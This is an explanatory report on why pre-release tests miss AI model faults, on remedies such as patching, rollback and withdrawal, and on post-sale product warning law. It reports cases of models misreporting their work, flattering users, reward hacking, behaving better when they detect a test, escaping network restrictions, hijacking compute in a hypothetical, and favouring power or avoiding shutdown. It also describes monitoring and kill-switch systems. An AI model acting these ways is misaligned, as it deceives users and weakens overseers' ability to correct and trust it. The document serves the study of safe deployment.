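But this case was easier than that of HH in April 2025, when the test results were good and only the testers objected. GPT-6.1 Astra's test results were bad. An assistant that misreports its work also annoys paying customers, whereas flattery had brought people back. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra did not test the hardest part of OpenAI's promise, which is to block a model that users like because a few experts think something is wrong with it.

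OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny at the time. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press story, noted that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. The previous week, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. Releasing a model with the same kind of fault would have been very hard to defend, even if OpenAI had not made the promise.

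News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra or abandoned it. Ray wrote in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that the company would not release the model, and Zeff reported that OpenAI would work on the safety of future models instead. On November 17, seven weeks after shelving Astra, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next models in the series.

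## Why do tests before release miss behaviors that users soon find?

OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty before the model reached customers, but 17 months earlier they had missed GPT-4o's flattery. Some behaviors are so rare that they never turn up in testing. Others are common, but the test conversations don't bring them out, nobody measures them, or the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual.

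### Too few trials

Suppose a developer runs n test conversations and sees no failures. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the developer can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p shows that these are rates above about 3/n.

After 100,000 tests without a failure, the model could still fail in 3 of every 100,000 conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, that could mean 300 failures a day. To get that limit down to one a day, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) made the same calculation for their own tests at OpenAI and found that a failure with a rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples.

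If a fault causes 300 failures a day and one affected person in 100 posts about it, about three posts will appear on the first day. This is partly why users find faults quickly, so a discovery within hours of release doesn't prove that the developer tested carelessly.

The 3/n limit depends on assumptions that often fail in practice:

- Each test must be a new, independent situation. A developer who asks 1,000 questions 100 times each has 100,000 answers but only 1,000 situations.
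- The test conversations must have the same mix of topics, lengths and users as real ones.
- Whoever checks the answers must recognize every failure. If the checker catches only half, the limit doubles to 600 failures a day.
- The failure rate must stay the same after release. It won't if the developer changes the system prompt, or if the model behaves differently when it is not in a test.

An unfamiliar behavior is harder to catch, because one odd answer among thousands looks like noise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 samples, the lowest rate they could count on detecting was about 0.003%. For a failure someone already knows how to spot, 100,000 tests give the same limit.

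Chatbots also answer the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without tricks to get around the models' refusals. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them.

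Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes could add up over so many of them. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would mark about 63% of the requests by mistake. But the same judge marked only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so the judge's errors probably explain only part of Llama's 74%.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Engineers estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records by studying how the largest floods grow as the record gets longer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied the same branch of statistics to language models:

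1. They estimate the chance that each test question draws out the bad behavior, even if the model usually refuses. They call this chance p the question's elicitation probability.
2. They convert p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare such a question is.
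4. They extend the line to the number of questions they expect after release.

In this invented example, the developer has 1,000 test questions, and the score rises by 0.5 each time the number of questions grows tenfold.

| Number of questions | Score of the worst question | Chance that it draws out the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −1.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −1.0 | 7% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.5 | 19% |
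| 100,000 (forecast) | 0 | 37% |

In this example, no test question produces the behavior more than 7% of the time, but the developer can expect some user to find a question that produces it more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, their estimate was within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and some missed by much more. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence.

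In most of these experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than checking whole answers. They also never forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of messages, while a popular chatbot handles billions. The method assumes that test questions and real questions come from the same distribution, and it requires someone to specify the behavior first.

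Angell and colleagues found a way to carry out the first step with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. They adjust a model's internal signals to make a less safe copy, collect harmful answers from the copy, and correct for how much more likely the copy was to give them. If the copy gives a harmful answer one time in five and is 2,000 times more likely than the original to give it, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. They also found that an innocuous rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one question is weak evidence that its paraphrases are low-risk.

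*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a quick first round of tests to choose which prompts to test more times. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for probability estimates as low as one in a billion. The rule can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

### Test conversations and real ones

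Developers often build tests from questions that are likely to cause trouble. These tests help show how bad a model's answers can get, but they are a poor measure of how often ordinary users will see bad ones. Microsoft, for instance, had not expected people to hold the long conversations in which its chatbot Sydney turned hostile.

Williams and colleagues measured how well one such test predicts real use. The test, OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", uses prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Across three releases of GPT-5 models, the real rate of some type of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The test correctly predicted the direction in seven of them, about what chance would produce. It found no extremist content in any of the four models compared, yet the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2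 and GPT-5.4.

### Behaviors nobody measured and changes nobody tested together

OpenAI's launch tests did not measure GPT-4o's flattery. The company was similarly surprised by GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the step as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the developer wanted. It is easy to write a test for this behavior after seeing it, but few people would think of it beforehand.

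Engineers also can't easily test every combination of changes. If they make ten changes to a model or product, they could release any of 1,024 combinations, and running 100,000 tests on each would take about 100 million tests. They can avoid most of that work by testing only the combination they plan to release, but the product keeps changing after release. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of the variation.

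Business customers write their own system prompts, and the developer can't try them all. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and used small samples to forecast how many would lead Claude to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. When no prompt in the sample had this effect, the forecasts were off by a factor of about ten on average. Claude was answering multiple-choice questions, so it might act differently in a real job.

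### Models that recognize a test

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It correctly labeled 99% to 100% of the conversations from traditional tests, and mislabeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

Recognizing a test distorts the results only if the model then behaves differently. OpenAI wrote on its alignment blog that awareness of a test had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference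 to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took a shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The author called the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 on the findings, says that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

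Suspecting a test doesn't necessarily change how a model acts, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that 96% of the results were misleading. Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring the effect of that suspicion on behavior. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company found internal signs of test awareness connected to a specific choice the model made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed outside a test.

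Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, it could still fail often in real use even if it passes 100,000 tests.

### Replaying real conversations on a new model

A developer can make tests more realistic by reusing users' past conversations. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues cut off a recent conversation after one of the user's messages, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and use another model to grade it. They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

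Replay predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, five more than the Challenging Prompts did. The replayed conversations also looked like real use to GPT-5.2, which labeled only 5.1% of them as tests. Counting small changes as well, the researchers compared 27 forecasts from each method:

| Forecast | Replay | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | 20 | 16 |
| False alarm: predicted a rise, but the rate fell | 2 | 5 |
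| Missed rise: predicted a fall, but the rate rose | 5 | 3 |
| No change predicted | 0 | 3 |

Replay therefore gave fewer false alarms but missed more rises, although some of those rises were tiny. Its predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. But for GPT-5.4, its predictions were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues blamed this error mainly on differences between their test setup and the live product, and they expected to be able to fix those differences.

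The researchers also revised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model was in use. They had registered a first set on March 6, 2026, and replaced it in April after improving the method, but before looking at the results.

OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, a fault just below that rate would appear almost 50 times a day. Replay is also harder with AI agents, which act through other software. A developer can't let an unreleased model edit live files, so OpenAI has another model imitate the software's responses. When that model had access to the original run, the code and past responses, its imitation was good enough that a model trying to tell the real run from the simulated one was right only about half the time.

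Privacy limits which conversations OpenAI can replay. It used only those of ChatGPT users who let the company learn from their data, and it removed identifying details first. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and anything sent through the API, which other companies use to build products. If a pharmacy chain built a chatbot through the API, its customers' conversations would not be in the sample, so OpenAI could miss a dangerous answer about pills that the model gives only with the chain's system prompt.

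Outside researchers have access to far less usage data than developers do. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to its release. Williams and colleagues report that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Estimates from the public data were much worse for agent-related behaviors, because few people used chatbots as agents when researchers collected the conversations.

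### Watching the model in use

After release, developers rely heavily on user reports, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only those that users notice and dislike.

Developers can also scan conversations automatically, but when a fault is rare, false alarms are likely to outnumber real ones. Suppose 300 of the day's 10 million conversations contain a failure, and the scanner catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. It would flag 270 real failures and about 10,000 harmless conversations. Employees who checked them all would read about 37 harmless private conversations for each failure they found. A general-purpose model's error rate can be far higher than 0.1%. GPT-5.2's was 5.4% in spotting tests.

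A company can protect privacy by having a model grade the conversations and showing its staff only the totals, much as OpenAI reported only overall rates from its replays. The totals show whether a problem is growing, but they don't identify anyone who needs a warning.

Monitoring an agent often means reading its written reasoning as well as its actions. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report on its pre-release tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

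In a staged rollout, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users first. This limits the harm but slows discovery. If 1% of users have the version, our example's 300 failures a day become three, and if one in 100 affected people reports the failure, the first complaint arrives after about a month on average. Common behaviors show up much sooner, but only if the developer measures the right thing, which OpenAI did not do in its A/B test of GPT-4o.

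### What could the developer have known?

OpenAI can't fairly blame bad luck for GPT-4o's flattery, which was common and had already worried the company's own specialists. Bad luck is a fair excuse when a developer misses a fault that occurs once in a million conversations.

Calculator hacking is harder to judge. Williams and colleagues found that their audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. But they ran the audit after the release, and OpenAI researchers first described the approach publicly in December. Before the release, OpenAI had the data but perhaps not the method. It would have a weaker excuse for missing such a behavior now, but a new company with no past conversations to replay would still have a fairly good one.

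Developers can also know how much uncertainty their tests leave, even when they can't predict which behavior will appear. Anyone can calculate the 3/n limit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models might recognize tests more often than the company believed. A company that understands this can still reasonably release a model, but it shouldn't treat clean test results as proof that a later complaint is mistaken.

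The first credible complaint makes testing much easier, because engineers no longer have to guess what to look for. If the user supplies the conversation, the engineers can rerun it 10,000 times overnight, which gives them a 95% chance of reproducing a failure that occurs, on average, in three of every 10,000 runs.

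## When is a patch enough, and when must a model be rolled back or withdrawn?

A patch is enough when the developer knows what causes the behavior, can test the fix on situations not used to develop it, and can keep people reasonably safe in the meantime. If any of these conditions isn't met and the possible harm is serious, the developer should return users to an earlier version, or end access if no earlier version is safer. Rollback depends on work done before release, because the developer can't return users to a model it no longer has or can't run.

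### Planning the remedy before the fault appears

O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023 that developers of the most capable models prepare a set of "deployment corrections" in advance. They borrowed the approach from cybersecurity, where companies have long kept written plans for responding to break-ins. Their corrections fall into five groups:

- restrictions on users, by blocking some people or admitting only an approved list;
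- limits on how often people or programs can call on the model;
- limits on what the model can do, such as filtering its answers or shortening the text it can take into account at once;
- limits on what people may use it for, such as a ban on high-stakes applications;
- shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

O'Brien and colleagues treat rollback mainly as a fallback for customers who would otherwise lose a service, not as a group of its own.

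The plan has four stages. During preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, decides what evidence will trigger a response, and agrees on fallbacks with customers. It then monitors the model in use and analyzes any alarms. During execution, it contains the damage, tells the authorities and customers, and looks for the root cause. In recovery, it tests the repair, decides whether to restore the service, and finds out why its earlier checks missed the fault.

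In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company goes through all four stages in one night. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of a new model's answers are unrelated to the questions. The company's limit for unsatisfactory answers is 3%, and exceeding it automatically cuts off access for everyone except a few essential customers. By 5 a.m., the security team has found that the unrelated answers all concern biology and concludes that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, but the plan lets the team's leader shut the model down without permission. The team later learns that the model itself had hijacked other users' requests to get more computing power.

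The company could not have written a specific test for that behavior, but it could decide in advance how many bad answers were too many and who could act on them at night. O'Brien and colleagues compare this authority to the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line.

A company might not withdraw a model because a shutdown can break customers' products, send those customers to competitors, and expose the company to legal claims if its contracts don't allow for interruptions. A cautious company takes these losses while a less cautious one keeps selling. Developers may therefore build poor tools for stopping a model, or demand too much evidence before using them. Possible solutions include refunds, contracts that permit emergency restrictions, and a shared insurance pool, like those in shipping, that would cover part of a company's losses when it had to withdraw a model.

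### What developers have adopted

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) found in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that these commitments left considerable gaps in monitoring after release and in responding to incidents. Developers have since filled some of those gaps. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies include commitments to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready, and testing schedules that can extend beyond release.

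OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company manages severe risks under newer legal requirements. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework includes an incident response plan and defines systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

A plan built around disasters of that size could leave out most of the faults users have actually found. A flattering chatbot is unlikely to kill 50 people in a single incident, though it may harm many people separately. OpenAI also has a broader practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff, and public release. In the Japanese press, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a model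 must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage, and that OpenAI investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Certainty | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Minutes to days | Everyone on the developer's service, or selected users | High if the developer knows what sets off the behavior | Blocks harmless uses too |
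| Prompt change | Hours | Products that use that prompt | Low to moderate, because the model may not follow it every time | Can make other answers worse |
| Retraining | Days to months | Users who move to the new version | Moderate, and hard to judge without new tests | Can introduce other faults |
| Rollback | Hours to a day or so, if prepared | Users of the faulty version | High if the fault arrived with the update, none if it is older | Loses improvements made since |
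| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Everyone who relies on the developer's servers | Very high | Ends the service, including its safe uses |

The speeds are rough. They leave out the time needed to notice the problem and decide what to do, which may well be longer than the time needed to act.

A prompt change is the natural first step for many faults because engineers can make and undo it quickly. OpenAI used one on GPT-4o while it prepared the rollback. But business customers that write their own system prompts won't receive the correction. A developer who adds a sentence for each new complaint also ends up with a long prompt whose instructions may interfere with each other.

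Engineers can roll back an update without knowing what caused a fault, as long as they have good reason to think the fault came with the update. A narrow restriction requires them to know more about the fault. For example, a cap on conversation length won't prevent a fault that also appears in short conversations.

### How a patch can hide a fault

Adding an instruction, as OpenAI did about goblins, leaves the fault in the model's weights, and anyone who knows about the instruction knows this. Retraining is easier to mistake for a complete fix because it changes the weights.

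Suppose a developer's model told the pharmacy's customer to take two tablets, and the developer then retrained it on 500 questions about missed tablets. The model might learn that doubling a dose can be dangerous, or it might learn only to give a warning whenever a question contains words like "missed" and "tablet". Testing it on similar questions wouldn't show which it had learned. If it had learned only the wording, it would still give a dangerous answer to a man who asks whether his mother can "catch up" on her heart drops. The patch would also have made the fault harder to find, because the obvious questions would no longer reveal it.

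*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models, in which training directly on cases like those in a test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas worked much better. Its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from acting well. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped.

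So some corrections carry over to new situations. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which describes the work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence. AI agents looked for ways to retrain a model to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy. Each training run took about 30 minutes on a single processor. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in audits with several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers who had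 up to eight hours each.

However, the agents could measure their progress because public tests for these failures already existed. A developer that has just learned of a new behavior has to build the test first. Even if OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4o quickly in April 2025, without a test for sycophancy it would have been unsure whether the new version was better.

Engineers should test a patch on complaints kept out of the training data and on different situations invented by people who did not write the patch. If the patched model answers 3,000 varied medicine questions without giving a dangerous answer, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1% by the 3/n limit. In a service that receives 10,000 such questions a day, that would mean ten dangerous answers a day. A 0.1% failure rate might be acceptable for an annoying verbal habit, but not for recommending a fatal dose.

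The cause of a behavior may also become harder to establish. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Engineers who rely on written reasoning could then miss why a model acted as it did, or conclude that a patch worked because they see no bad motive in that reasoning. Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect the model's internal activity directly, partly to find the root causes of unwanted behavior.

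### What a rollback needs

A developer can roll back a model only if it has kept an earlier version and has evidence that this version is safer in the relevant respect. An older version isn't necessarily safer. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was apparently also too flattering, though less so. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario of the hijacked requests, the company refuses to restore any earlier model until it knows whether those models can do the same thing. Once engineers can reproduce a fault, they can test each stored version for it and use the results to choose which one to restore.

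An older version may have other problems that later updates fixed. If it is easier to trick into giving instructions for making a weapon, a rollback that stops flattery could increase a much worse risk. The developer may have to add the newer filters to the older model and test the two together.

The company also needs spare computing capacity, because it usually has to run both versions during the switch. For example, a service might have 1,000 servers, of which 900 are busy with the faulty version. Engineers would load the old version onto the 100 spare servers and move a ninth of the users to it, which would free another 100 servers for the next round. Moving everyone would take nine rounds, or 18 hours at two hours a round. With no spare servers, the company would have to turn some users away to begin the rollback. If the old version needs more computing power for each answer than the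 faulty one, the company could run out of capacity partway through.

The surrounding software also has to work with the old model. A newer version may accept longer documents or call other programs in a different format, and customers may have built products that depend on these changes. A developer can find these problems in a practice run on a small share of traffic before every major update. That seems a modest burden for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

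### People and businesses that depend on a model

OpenAI learned how attached people could become to a model when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users had built their work around the older model, and others missed it as a companion. After many complained, Altman promised within about a day to bring it back for paying customers, and OpenAI did so within a week. In late January 2026 the company announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still several hundred thousand people.

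OpenAI removed GPT-4o because it had a newer model, not as an emergency measure. But a company withdrawing a companion-like model for safety reasons would face the same distress from users, probably with less time to prepare them. The warmth that made GPT-4o risky for some users was also what many of them valued, so restoring the model eased their loss but also prolonged any harm.

If the fault is mild, the developer can announce a date for withdrawing the old model well ahead, let people save their conversations, and make the replacement available alongside it. Two weeks' notice may be too short for someone who talks to the chatbot every day. If the fault is grave, such as encouraging suicide, two weeks may be much too long, and the developer has to act first and offer support afterward. People also tend to become more attached to a model the longer it stays in use, which is another reason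 to act early.

Developers often let business customers stay on a specific version of a model, so that updates don't change how the customers' software behaves. This protects them from faults introduced in later updates, but if their version already has the fault, a patch to the latest version doesn't reach them. The developer then has to either persuade each customer to upgrade, or withdraw the older version and accept that some products will stop working.

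O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that let the developer restrict a model in an emergency and require customers in critical fields to keep a backup, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The developer would contact those customers first. Uptime guarantees should make an exception for these emergencies, or the developer will be under pressure to restore a dangerous model quickly. They caution that some customers may still not build an adequate backup.

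Patching, rolling back and withdrawing a model all work poorly once its developer has released the weights for anyone to download. The developer can publish a corrected version and warn people about the old one, but it can't delete their copies or make them switch. The same problem arises if someone steals a closed model's weights and leaks them.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale AI services run in data centers belonging to a few cloud companies, which could identify who is running a dangerous model and cut them off. But these companies couldn't stop someone from running a small model on a laptop. A developer that publishes weights therefore has to make its withdrawal decision before release, when it knows least about how the model behaves in use. That justifies testing open models more, and perhaps offering them only through the developer's own servers for a period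 before releasing the weights.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI interrupted work on its models at least three times in 2026. The first of these followed a discovery much like those users make after a release. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company reported that limited use by its own staff had exposed new kinds of failure that its tests had missed in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, then used the failures to build new tests and improve training.

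On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training of an upcoming model, Astra, for two weeks. It had judged that Astra posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's existing *Preparedness Framework* requires enough safeguards during the development of any model that reaches this level, even if the company has no plan to release it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this rule as a commitment to pause. The article also reported that Astra had played no part in a July attack, in which a separate research model escaped its restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

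The last and best-documented pause began on September 20. 日本時事新聞 reports that an AI agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent blocks.

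It has since built a central halt system. As OpenAI's *Control Room* explains, the system stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and flags a job.
2. The job's identification number goes to Control Room, which marks it as stopped.
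3. When the job next asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses.

The 35 seconds come from permissions that the software stores briefly before checking again. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working. Researchers don't have to build a stop button into each program, so there is no risk of them forgetting to add one.

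This is good evidence that a company can prepare to stop a model quickly, but weaker evidence about released products. Control Room covers research, and according to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its customer services already have their own way to take a model offline. Stopping a training job also doesn't interrupt service to customers. The 35 seconds don't include the time a person or automatic monitor takes to decide to stop the job, and in September stopping the job was apparently not the only slow part.

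The pauses also bear on the fear that a cautious company will fall behind its competitors. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may be right about its safeguards, but a company whose competitors keep working has a clear reason to end a pause early. OpenAI has since argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run of this kind. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing.

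### Choosing a remedy

A developer can estimate the harm of waiting by multiplying four numbers: conversations per day, the failure rate, the average harm from each failure, and the days until a tested fix is ready. At 300 failures a day, waiting two weeks for a fix allows 4,200 more failures. When the failure rate is uncertain, the developer should repeat the calculation with a pessimistic one, as the FAA should have done with the Boeing 737 MAX.

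The choice then depends on severity, on whether people can undo the harm, on how sure the engineers are of the cause, and on how long a tested fix will take:

- If the harm is minor or easy to undo, patch the product while it stays in use.
- If the harm could be grave or permanent, stop people's exposure before looking for the cause. A restriction is enough only if the engineers know that it covers the whole hazard.
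- If the fault came with an update and an earlier version does better on a test for it, roll back.
- If no earlier version is safer, withdraw the model, or at least the affected use.
- Whenever a faulty model stays in use, set a date for the tested fix. If the date passes, move to the stronger remedy.

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide what to do about a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Most users faced only silly praise, but a few might stop taking medication or act on a delusion, and OpenAI could not undo that. Its engineers did not yet know the cause, and retraining the model would probably have taken weeks. The previous version had been in use until a few days before, so going back would disrupt users very little. Under the rule, the right response was a rollback, with a prompt change to reduce the harm during the switch, and OpenAI did both.

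The rule also applies to the milder version OpenAI restored. There was a fair case for keeping it while working on a patch, but OpenAI should have immediately built a sycophancy test, compared that version with earlier ones, and set a date for a better model. If that version had proved much more flattering than its predecessor, OpenAI should have restored an earlier one, even if it was somewhat worse at coding.

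## When does product law require a warning or a recall after sale?

In the United States, a company that learns of a danger after selling a product may have to warn its customers, but it seldom has to recall the product unless the government orders it to. The duty to warn comes mainly from tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, and it varies from state to state. The duty applies to products, and courts have only begun to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product.

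### When a seller has to warn

Many state courts look to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a statement of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It binds nobody until a court adopts it. Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm that results from its failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable seller would have given the warning. A reasonable seller would do so when all of these conditions hold:

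1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. A warning can reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Manufacturers have long feared this duty because it has no obvious end. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2003), James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the law professors who drafted the Restatement, called post-sale warnings a "monster duty", and the four conditions were meant to limit it. Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post Sale Duty to Warn* (2016) sets out the main disagreement. Opponents of the duty point out that a manufacturer may not know who owns a product that has changed hands several times. Supporters reply that the manufacturer receives the reports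 of trouble and is best placed to pass them on.

State courts have split over section 10. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted its test in a case about a farm cultivator. LexPlug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* explains that the court also required judges to give juries the specific factors, because a general instruction to consider what was reasonable did not account for the burdens a manufacturer faces after a sale. A Pennsylvania court, in an opinion by Judge Lally-Green, declined to recognize a duty to warn after sale when the product had no defect at the time of sale. The injured man's side had argued for that duty in a case about a 1964 refrigeration system whose maker had not told a customer about a device it later recommended.

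Minnesota's highest court found in *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018) that the maker of a ventilator motor had no duty to warn users of a possible fire hazard after the sale, although it let other claims over the motor go ahead. A developer with chatbot users in every state therefore can't assume one rule applies to all of them.

A "should know" standard makes it risky for a company to avoid looking for faults. New Jersey's product liability statute covers dangers that a manufacturer "reasonably should discover" after the product leaves its control, according to Riker Danzig's *After The Sale*. Under a rule like that, Microsoft could not defend itself just by showing that no senior employee had read the forum complaint about Sydney. A court would ask whether a reasonable company testing a chatbot on the public would have read it.

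### How the conditions fit a chatbot

Suppose the pharmacy chain discovers on Thursday evening that, since Monday, its chatbot has been telling customers to take a double dose after missing one. The chain can identify from its logs which account holders received that answer, and they presumably believe it. It can message them within minutes, and the customers can call a pharmacist before taking the tablets. A double dose may be fatal and the messages cost almost nothing, so this case easily meets all four conditions. A manufacturer of farm machinery would rarely have such good records.

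The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a harder case. OpenAI knew of the problem within days and could have put a notice inside ChatGPT, but most users would have had no action to take. If each of the roughly 500 million weekly users had spent ten seconds reading it, they would have spent about 1.4 million hours in total. OpenAI could have sent the notice only to users who had asked about medicine or a major life decision, but it would have had to search private conversations to find them.

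OpenAI could also argue that no warning was needed because the rollback had removed the risk. But a warning could still have helped anyone who had already acted on the model's advice.

A developer can't always contact the people at risk. Some use a chatbot without an account. Others use a product that a business built on the developer's model, and only the business knows who they are. The developer would then have to warn the business and rely on it to warn its users. Boeing similarly depended on airlines to tell pilots about MCAS.

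### Why a duty to recall is rarer

Section 11 of the Restatement is much narrower. Bexis (2024), who writes on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, quotes its text. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller begins one voluntarily. In either case, the injured person must also show that the seller carried out the recall unreasonably.

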